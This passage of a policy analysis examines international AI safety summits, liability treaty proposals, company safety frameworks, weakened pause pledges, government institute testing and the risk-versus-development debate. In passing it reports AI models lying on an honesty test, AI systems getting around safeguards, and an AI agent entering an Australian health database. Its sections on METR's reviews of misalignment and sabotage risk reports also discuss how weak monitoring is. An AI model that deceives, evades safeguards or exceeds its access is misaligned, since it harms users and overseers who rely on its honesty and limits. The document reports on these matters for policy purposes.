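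Article 14 of the convention requires countries that join to provide "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI systems. They must also give the people affected enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain to the authorities. But the duty to provide remedies applies only as far as a country's other international obligations require and its own legal system allows. Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. The convention has no strict liability, compulsory insurance or fund, so it would not help a factory owner whom Westmark's agent had put out of business.

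Most other proposals concentrate on prevention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty on aims and procedures, with protocols to add the details. Under a protocol on public safety, low-risk AI would need no international rules and riskier AI would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could develop extremely dangerous ones until adequate safeguards existed. States would also create an agency to monitor compliance and a mechanism to settle disputes. The paper suggests protocols on other subjects, such as access, benefit sharing and military uses, but not on liability.

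Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most such proposals would regulate models above a threshold of computing power. The thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, well below the 10^26 in the American state laws. Their own proposed treaty would let the network of AI safety institutes audit developers above a threshold and pause development if the risk was unacceptable. This would turn one of the summits' lasting products into an enforcement body. But the paper also quotes the British institute's warning that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and inspectors with the power to pause development would have to do roughly that.

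The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on things that AI must never do, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December, they had still not reached such an agreement.

The most prominent official proposal came in November at Bridgetown, where António Guterres asked for a risk management framework within one year. Xinhua reports that he wanted common testing and oversight, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. In July he had told delegates in Geneva that countries should align on how to "assign responsibility", according to UNRIC, but allAfrica's list of what the November proposal covers does not include liability.

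A year is enough time to write a set of principles but very little time to agree a treaty. After the Torrey Canyon spill, governments took more than two and a half years to adopt the oil convention, then more than five years to bring it into force. They had a recent disaster to motivate them, and no major power opposed the idea of global governance, whereas the United States now opposes it for AI.

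### The Nuclear Security Summits

Summits can speed up a treaty that already exists. Between 2010 and 2016, leaders met four times, in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and Washington again, to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Their communiqués, like the Bletchley Declaration, were not legally binding. But the organisers encouraged each leader to bring a specific national pledge, which diplomats called a "house gift", and to report at the next summit on what the country had done.

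At the nuclear security summits, many governments pledged to ratify a 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original convention mainly covered material in international transport, and the amendment obliged states to protect it at home as well. Two-thirds of the convention's members had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect. Around 35 had ratified it by the first summit, and 102 had by the time it took effect on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

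The summits only partly explain the ratifications, because the International Atomic Energy Agency also pressed for them and some of the states that ratified had never attended a summit. Still, a leader who had made a public pledge and would soon meet the same leaders again had a good reason to push ratification through parliament. The United States, which had started the series, ratified only in 2015, a year before it hosted the final summit.

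The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The nuclear amendment was complete before the summits began, so leaders only had to ratify it, whereas nobody has drafted an AI liability treaty. Nuclear material is also easier to count than AI models, and most of it is under government control or licence. A country gives up little to its competitors by guarding its uranium better, but compulsory insurance would raise AI developers' costs, and their host governments would worry about losing business to countries without it. Russia's absence from the last nuclear summit did not stop the amendment, which Russia had already ratified, but an AI liability treaty without the United States would leave out the home country of most leading developers.

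The Swiss hosts of the 2027 Geneva summit could still ask governments to bring "house gifts", meaning national commitments. These could be ratifications of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Switzerland signed in March 2025, or a mandate to negotiate a liability protocol. The mandate would help victims abroad more, because the convention gives them no fund to claim from.

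## Whether the summits have made AI development safer

National pledges at Geneva would be worth more if the earlier pledges had changed what AI developers do. Changing developers' behavior is the most direct of the five routes, because a company can test more carefully or hold back a model without a court or parliament.

An AI company that makes a safety commitment at a summit may then publish a document, change its practices and reduce a risk, but it could stop after any of these steps. Similarly, a landlord who promises smoke alarms may post a fire plan and even fit the alarms, but the tenants are safer only if the alarms wake them in time. There is far more evidence about the documents AI companies have published than about whether they have reduced risk.

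### Who has published a safety framework

Sixteen companies originally made the Seoul commitments, and Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI have since joined them. All twenty promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In the latest full count, from December 2025, METR found that twelve had published them. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other eight.

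| What the company has published | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung Electronics (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) |

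Z.ai and Mistral AI still had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers seven of the twenty signatories and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one.

The deadline probably made a difference. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the November update *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Several companies had shown little sign of writing a framework before the Seoul summit, so this is the best evidence that a summit changed what companies did.

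A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. Gallagher reports that xAI had published a draft consisting largely of placeholders and did not produce a fuller version until August 2025.

A company can also write a framework without signing a summit commitment. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never made the Seoul commitments, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

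DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest models already available. For the upper two tiers, an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of the weights. If DeepSeek plans to release a model openly, it also tests the model without the safeguards used on its own website, because the downloaded weights won't include them (刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). As a written policy, this is more than Z.ai had published by June, although Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments.

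Frameworks describe how a company will test its models, but published test results are much rarer, at least in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, including models from the Seoul signatories Z.ai and MiniMax. It could match published safety results to only 31 models (3.6%), and only nine had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of the companies may have tested in private. The count also includes models from before the Seoul summit, so it cannot show whether the two signatories improved afterwards.

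### What the frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul text calls for each company to set risk thresholds and promise to stop if it cannot keep the risk below them. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine stated conditions for halting a model's release, and eight stated conditions for halting its development.

By December 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had published policies with conditions for halting both development and deployment, the two parts of their strictest Seoul promise. The six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework had conditions for neither and concentrated on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

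Outside researchers scored the same twelve frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These are harsh standards for a young industry, but the researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice of its rivals on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Vague wording was a large part of the problem, because readers could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

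### Scoring what companies do

The most careful study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises covers an earlier set, made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They answered these questions for all 16 signatories, using the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

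The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, though several got full marks only because they make neither. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The abstract gives the average for weight security as 17% and the results section as 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because no company met more than two of the three criteria, and five companies with two points each would bring the average to only 20.8%.)

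A zero in this study means that the company published no adequate evidence. A company with excellent server security may have good reasons not to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that the scores do not show whether companies changed anything because of their commitments.

Ten of the 16 companies also made the Seoul commitments. Their scores average 63%, while the other six average less than 40%. The gap may not be due to Seoul, because the ten include all the big frontier developers, which have larger safety teams and publish more. The evidence also stops before the deadline for safety frameworks. The study is mainly useful as a warning that companies neglect promises that are burdensome and hard for outsiders to see, and the Seoul commitments include several of these.

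The Future of Life Institute's index measures more recent conduct. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. One indicator is whether the company kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework.

| Company | Made the Seoul commitments | Framework published by June 2026 | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
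|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | F | F |

Signing the Seoul commitments is a poor predictor of these grades. Mistral AI and xAI both signed but scored below Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign. Publishing a framework is a better predictor, but xAI published one and still received a failing overall grade.

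The index has weaknesses too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share that concern. Mistral AI told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in the controls they need. That may explain part of a low grade, but not the missing framework.

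Some ratings also depend on what companies report about themselves. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented and was unsure about Meta's. By July 2026, it recorded Meta's as substantially implemented and xAI's as still in progress. Meta answered the institute's 2026 survey and xAI did not, which may partly explain the change.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

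Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports its safety tests. The card was still missing two weeks later. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models, but its spokesperson did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested this one. Google published a report on the model some weeks after the launch.

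That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, now lists 63 signatories (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). According to TIME, the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and they wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent". Google has since said that it shared the model with the British institute only after releasing it.

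PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* presents the breach as clear. The Seoul text supports only part of the charge:

- **Testing before release.** Late publication doesn't prove that Google skipped the risk assessment it had promised.
- **Giving an institute access.** The Seoul text does not require it.
- **Publishing results.** The promise of public reporting sets no deadline for any particular model, so a delay of weeks goes against its spirit more than its wording.
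- **Explaining the role of outsiders.** Google could have kept this promise with one sentence, but when a reporter asked, it said nothing on the point. This is the strongest part of the complaint.

Google had made clearer promises elsewhere to publish such reports. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington campaign group, told Fortune that Google had committed to them at the White House in 2023 and again under a G7 code. The parliamentarians had an obvious reason to cite the Seoul summit instead, since their government had co-hosted it.

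The Seoul commitments gave the parliamentarians a text to hold Google to, and the press coverage caused the company some embarrassment, but Google probably did not change its habits. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Asked about this, a spokesperson first told Gallagher's organisation that the old evaluations still applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

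Other signatories have interpreted their own rules loosely. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. One week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not cover coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cyber capability. Its framework seemed to call for safeguards against misalignment in models with that rating, but OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act alone for long periods. Nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle either dispute before the model was released.

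### The promise to stop

Of the six companies with rules for halting both development and release, the four most prominent have since loosened theirs. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The other two companies are G42 and Microsoft.

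The companies' documents show how this happened. Under the framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Meta would "stop development" of a model that had reached the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. Meta has since replaced that framework. Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists the current version, 3.4, and eight earlier ones, four of which date from between February and May 2026.

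Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, gave as a reason that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. If finding such a capability means six months without a new product, everyone involved has a reason to hope the tests don't find one, and perhaps to choose tests that are less likely to. A strict promise to stop can therefore make the testing less honest, unless somebody independent does it.

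The Seoul commitments let companies revise their frameworks, but the promise to hold back a dangerous model does not depend on what competitors do. A company that released such a model because a rival had done so would break the commitment it made to governments in Seoul, even if its latest framework allowed the release. The governments that hosted the summit have drawn little attention to this.

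Companies' actions in the autumn of 2026 look better than what they wrote. OpenAI announced on 18 November that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to allow time for better safeguards. 刘 reports both decisions, which are close to what the Seoul text describes. But neither company appears to have cited Seoul, and a two-month pause is much easier than abandoning a product.

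Governments can also stop a release themselves. In June 2026, within days of the launch of Anthropic's new model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it on national security grounds. No summit commitment has had as quick or as visible an effect.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support slowing or pausing frontier development if well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. They did not say what would trigger a pause or who would decide. The condition is convenient for them because it is unlikely to be met soon. But it also accurately describes a problem that no company can solve alone, and an international summit is one of the few places where somebody could try to solve it.

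### Whether the risk has fallen

The absence of a catastrophe is very little evidence that the summits have made AI development safer. If the chance of an AI disaster had been 1% a year and the Seoul commitments had cut it to 0.5%, three years without a disaster would have been about 98.5% likely with the commitments and 97% likely without them. Those probabilities are too close for three years without a disaster to show whether the commitments had reduced the risk.

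The alternative is to examine a company's argument that its models are safe, as METR has done repeatedly for Anthropic. The first report it reviewed, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a catastrophe. In March 2026, METR published its review of another report, on Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic had shared an unredacted copy (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

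In August 2026 Anthropic published a new risk report, covering the period up to mid-July, which raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

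Every published framework is supposed to keep risk low as models improve by linking each new level of capability to stronger safeguards. If risk is low today because models have limited capabilities, the frameworks have not yet been needed to keep it low, and the protection that comes from limited capabilities shrinks with each better model.

A framework could still be useful as a warning system, because it requires the company to keep checking how capable its models are. METR's doubts about the methods make that less likely too. Anthropic's framework got the best grade of any company's in the Future of Life Institute's index, so there is little reason to expect more from the others.

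The review covers only one company and one kind of risk. Safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block questions about biological weapons, may reduce risk more than the safeguards METR examined. METR could find these faults only because Anthropic had written down its reasoning and shown METR material that the public did not see. That is a benefit of publication, though it falls well short of making AI safe. The Seoul summit deserves little credit for it, because Anthropic's first framework predates the summit and the companies left outside review optional there.

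### Testing by government institutes

The government institutes have produced more concrete results. In 2025 the American institute found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. Together, they could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. In September of that year, OpenAI reported that it had fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on gaps in its safeguards against biological misuse. Finding and removing a specific danger is better evidence of reduced risk than any framework provides.

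Joint testing by several countries has had more modest results. In the network's first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's model Llama 3.1 to see whether their results would be comparable. In a later exercise, testers compared safeguards in ten languages and found that they were often weaker outside English. These exercises have mainly improved testing methods. This work is useful because a shared standard for dangerous models would mean little if two institutes could test the same model and reach different conclusions, but it has not yet kept a dangerous model off the market.

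Access to models depends on the goodwill of the companies. The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a company can hand over a model late despite the promises of early access made at Bletchley. Formal agreements are firmer than such promises. In the study of the White House promises, only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the American institute direct access to their models.

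South Korea's institute reached an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, according to IANS' *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026). South Korea was the fourth country to do so, after the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The two sides plan to work on a global framework for evaluating AI security and on tests suited to the Korean language. Each deal is between one government and OpenAI, and most members of the network don't have one. Kenya's government, for example, has to rely on what others find and choose to share.

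### The uses of the International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that the Bletchley summit commissioned has mostly influenced other documents. California's legislators quoted it when they considered SB 53, and lawyers may one day use it to show that a harm was foreseeable. Researchers have used it to decide what to study. In 2025, scientists from several countries used it as the starting point for the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) continues that work, with sections on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and how to build secure facilities for testing.

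There is much less evidence that the report has changed decisions inside companies. The government-funded report is candid about the weakness of the summits' other products. According to its November 2025 update, many measures in the frameworks are voluntary, and companies had kept earlier promises inconsistently. Gallagher notes that Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 edition, judged the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders had done little to check compliance.

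### Incident reporting between countries

Progress has been slowest on telling other countries when something goes wrong. After the Paris meeting of November 2026, Emmanuel Macron wrote that everyone there had made commitments on three priorities, including sharing alerts better after a serious incident (Stanciuc reproduces the post). The declaration is worded more tentatively and is too recent for anyone to judge its results.

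The existing reporting arrangements are mostly national. California and the EU require developers to report serious incidents to their own authorities. China requires providers to report unlawful AI-generated content, and its non-binding safety guidance encourages sharing information about risks with other countries, according to the Future of Life Institute. None of these measures requires one government to warn another. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database in 2026, no summit text gave Australia a right to be told.

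Companies do exchange some information among themselves. All 16 in the White House study belonged to an information-sharing forum, but Wang and colleagues found evidence that the forum shared information about risks in only seven cases. Under a separate G7 scheme that began in February 2025, developers can publish answers to a long questionnaire that includes questions about incident management. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have submitted answers, while Meta, Mistral AI and xAI have not. Because the questionnaire is yearly, it cannot replace immediate warnings about emergencies such as a model escaping.

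### What would exist without the summits

One could argue that the summits' main achievement is the institutes, their network and the scientific report, and that the declarations hardly matter. A sceptic would answer that governments worried about AI would have created all three anyway.

The sceptic is right that companies make voluntary pledges with or without a summit. The White House collected its first set in 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Around the start of October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another there, which covers outside audits and oversight by company boards (유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*). A month later, Google and Meta did not join the 2026 Paris Declaration. In December, several leading developers agreed to ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III at a Scottish country house, according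 to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies seem willing to sign pledges wherever an important host invites them. The Seoul summit added a deadline, which most of these pledges lack, and that seems to be the part that worked.

How much the summits contributed to the creation of AI safety institutes varies by country. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up in the spring of 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so it would probably exist in some form without the summit. The summit did help it reach agreements with companies, because chief executives found it awkward to refuse access at an event with the prime minister. South Korea opened its institute six months after hosting its own summit in Seoul, and seems less likely to have done so as soon without it. The network of institutes came directly out of the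 Seoul summit.

The International AI Safety Report is the result most clearly attributable to the summits, since the governments at Bletchley asked for it and no existing body was doing the same work. That attribution will weaken with time, because the UN now has its own scientific panel, which could take over much of the task if the summits ended after Geneva. Nobody can yet take over the testing, because it needs staff with rare skills, secure computers and the cooperation of a few companies, and only a handful of governments have all three.

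## How the summits weigh risk against development

The Bletchley summit was almost entirely about testing dangerous models. Each later host gave testing a smaller share of the programme, until a series of accidents in the summer of 2026 returned it to the top of the agenda. No summit made liability a separate theme, but arguments about liability and safety rules are both ultimately about how much useful AI a government would give up to avoid harm.

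### How safety lost its place and got it back

Safety was the only theme at Bletchley and one of three at Seoul. Paris had five themes in February 2025: public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance. New Delhi had seven working groups, one of them on "safe and trusted AI". These counts are a crude measure, since a host can give most of a summit's time to one theme. But the wording also changed, from presenting safety as a goal to presenting security as a way to get more people to use AI. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". In New Delhi, according to Brookings, governments endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a foundation for trust and economic benefits.

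The hosts' interests explain much of this. South Korea is home to two of the three biggest makers of memory chips, so it had little reason to hold a meeting only about AI's dangers. More than 100 unions, rights groups and experts had also complained before the Bletchley summit that its agenda neglected harms people were already suffering.

France wanted investment in AI, and at the 2025 summit Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of it. The European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Few governments wanted to look slow to develop AI after the events of the previous few weeks, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

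Brookings says the New Delhi agenda arose because much of the world wants to take part in AI and fears that high costs, regulation or unsuitable systems will shut it out.

The reasons for the turn in autumn 2026 are better documented. In the Call for Control, leaders cited warnings from scientists and executives, and AI systems that had got around safeguards. On 12 September, Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia called the fears overblown, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. France, which had made safety a minor theme in 2025, organised a UN Security Council session on malicious use and loss of control.

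The leaders' Call for Control sought stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", so it was not simply a return to Bletchley. The Dutch government's text of the 2026 Paris Declaration lists a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" first among the agreed priorities, as an investor would.

### The American refusal

JD Vance told the Paris summit in 2025 that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity. His best argument was that when a large company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would protect the public or protect the company from smaller rivals.

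Trump went further at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, dismissing proposals for international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would not accept, according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. He argued that whoever masters the technology first wins. He also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which is a poor argument, since a great deal of evidence supports the climate warnings. But he did say "we have to be careful". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he expected the Justice Department to keep watch.

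A defender of the policy could argue, more persuasively than Trump did, that the United States already has courts, prosecutors and export controls, and can act through them faster than any international body could. The Commerce Department showed this in June when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. An international regulator would need the consent of dozens of governments, would probably bind only those that chose to comply, and could reveal secrets to a rival.

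This case is sound on speed, but it leaves out people abroad. American prosecutors do not work for an Australian patient or a bank in Barbados. The approach also gives companies little certainty, because they cannot plan around a power that depends on the president's mood. Roytburg reports that after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that his administration had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name.

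The American refusal to accept global governance also has limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Brookings reads this as possible openness to voluntary cooperation. American officials at the summit also offered other countries chips, cloud services and models as a route to "sovereign" AI. They gave up nothing by endorsing the declaration, and the trip may have won them customers. In November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

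### China's organisation and the channel with Washington

At Bletchley, the Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui said that all countries, whatever their size, had equal rights to develop and use AI. China has built its policy on that idea. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, and in July 2026 it secured agreement on it.

China argues that a few rich countries should not write the rules for a technology they dominate. Many governments find this persuasive because the United States limits chip exports, which can make its talk of safety look like an excuse to stay ahead. But China's own companies rarely publish safety tests, and China signed neither the Call for Control nor the 2026 Paris Declaration, so it may want a bigger say in the rules while still preferring lenient ones.

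Neither the United States nor China would join those texts, but on 26 September the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The announcement followed a three-day meeting in Washington between Trump and Xi Jinping. The governments also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The visit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, according to the report, and the Chinese statement gave few details.

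Even so, a working channel between the two governments could do more for safety than most summit declarations, since no summit text obliges one government to warn another about an escaped model. But it would help only those two governments, and it would not address compensation.

### The European and access cases

The European Union argues that rules help a market grow, because hospitals will not buy diagnostic systems they cannot trust and developers would rather meet one set of requirements than 27 national ones. If that is right, liability and safety rules recover part of their cost by increasing sales. The EU has become less sure of this argument. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But the new product liability rules are going ahead, so Europe will still have some of the strongest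 rights to compensation in the world.

India starts from the harm of going without AI. A clinic with no doctor may do better with an imperfect diagnostic model than with nothing, and delaying such a model may seem prudent in London but lead to deaths in Bihar. India also has 22 official languages, many of which foreign models handle poorly. Its national AI guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles, but they also recommend grading liability by what each company does, how risky the system is and whether the company took proper care.

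Barbados also wants access, but at Bridgetown Mia Mottley demanded that companies pay for the harm their agents do as well. The demand makes sense because Barbados imports all its frontier AI, so the profits and most of the safety staff are abroad while the losses would be at home. Strict liability would therefore cost Barbadian companies almost nothing. But a developer might stop serving a market of under 300,000 people rather than accept a risk it cannot price. Small states would have more bargaining power if they adopted the rule together.

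Macron has moved towards this view. He told the UN in September that every region should build its own computing power and models, and that countries needed the capacity to audit AI "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### Companies that ask for rules, and their critics

The day after Trump's speech, leading developers asked the Security Council for international safety standards. They warned of systems that escape human control, help people make biological weapons or concentrate power in too few hands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) summarises Altman's and Amodei's proposals as human control, common testing standards and the prevention of misuse,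 a list that does not include paying victims.

Their case for common standards is good. A company that spends six months on tests loses customers to one that spends six days, and a shared rule removes that disadvantage. One recognised test would also be cheaper than a different one in each country. Vance's suspicion still applies, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But Huang, who rejected the warnings, sells chips to nearly everyone in the AI race and would lose money if it slowed down. Commercial interest is a reason to check the arguments on both sides, but it doesn't by itself show which side is right.

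The critics disagree about what is wrong. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has long objected to letting companies define the problem and assess their own work. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which it wrote with two other American groups, called for companies to be required to prove at each stage that their systems were not harmful, and for governments to enforce existing law at once. Moving the burden of proof to companies would help victims in court more than any summit promise.

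CeSIA, the French group that, according to Stanciuc, found the 2026 Paris Declaration toothless, is more concerned with catastrophe. It helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines and wants governments to agree on limits that no developer may cross. Without these limits, evaluators could use a common framework to measure a danger precisely, but the company could still decide what to do about it.

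In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination in the September appeals but thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts want to go further, with a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

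### Does liability slow useful development?

Opponents of liability often just assert that it kills innovation. Laid out in steps, the argument is better than that:

1. A developer that may have to pay for harm will spend more on precautions, insurance and lawyers, or keep some products off the market.
2. Many people who benefit from a model never pay its developer. If a laboratory finds a drug target with it and publishes the result, every other laboratory can use it free.
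3. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will hold back some models that would have done more good than harm.
4. Courts make mistakes. A jury sees the injured person in front of it but not the thousands the model helped, so it may award too much.
5. Developers in countries with weaker liability will build what the cautious ones leave out, and the harm will happen anyway.

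The reply is that someone always pays for the harm. If the developer does not, strangers do, in effect subsidising a product they may never have used. A company that is profitable only because others bear its losses is not obviously useful.

A numerical example helps to show where the two sides differ. Suppose Northgate AI, the invented developer, could earn $100 million from a coding agent that will probably do $130 million of damage to other people's systems. People who never pay Northgate will gain $80 million from free software written with the agent.

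Without liability, Northgate releases the agent. Society gains $180 million and loses $130 million, so it is $50 million better off overall, although the victims are worse off. With full liability and no way to make the agent safer, Northgate would lose $30 million by releasing it, so it would cancel the release. In this case the opponents of liability are right, because society misses out on the $50 million net gain.

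Now suppose Northgate could spend $20 million on safeguards that halve the damage to $65 million. It has no financial reason to do so unless it is liable for the damage. If it is liable, it buys the safeguards, pays the victims in full for their $65 million in losses and keeps $15 million. The free users still gain their $80 million, so society is $95 million better off.

The dispute depends on whether affordable precautions exist and how much of a model's benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. If this wider benefit is very large, a government can reward the developer directly, with grants or public contracts, and still make it compensate victims, rather than leaving them to fund research by bearing their own losses.

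The argument about rival countries is weaker than it sounds, because liability usually depends on where a company sells or where the damage occurs. A Chinese developer selling in Europe faces the same product rules as a French one. It can avoid liability only by leaving the market or keeping its assets where courts can't reach them. The point about courts' mistakes is harder to answer, though a negligence standard partly addresses it by letting a court weigh a model's benefits, as Ramakrishnan notes.

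### What happened in other industries

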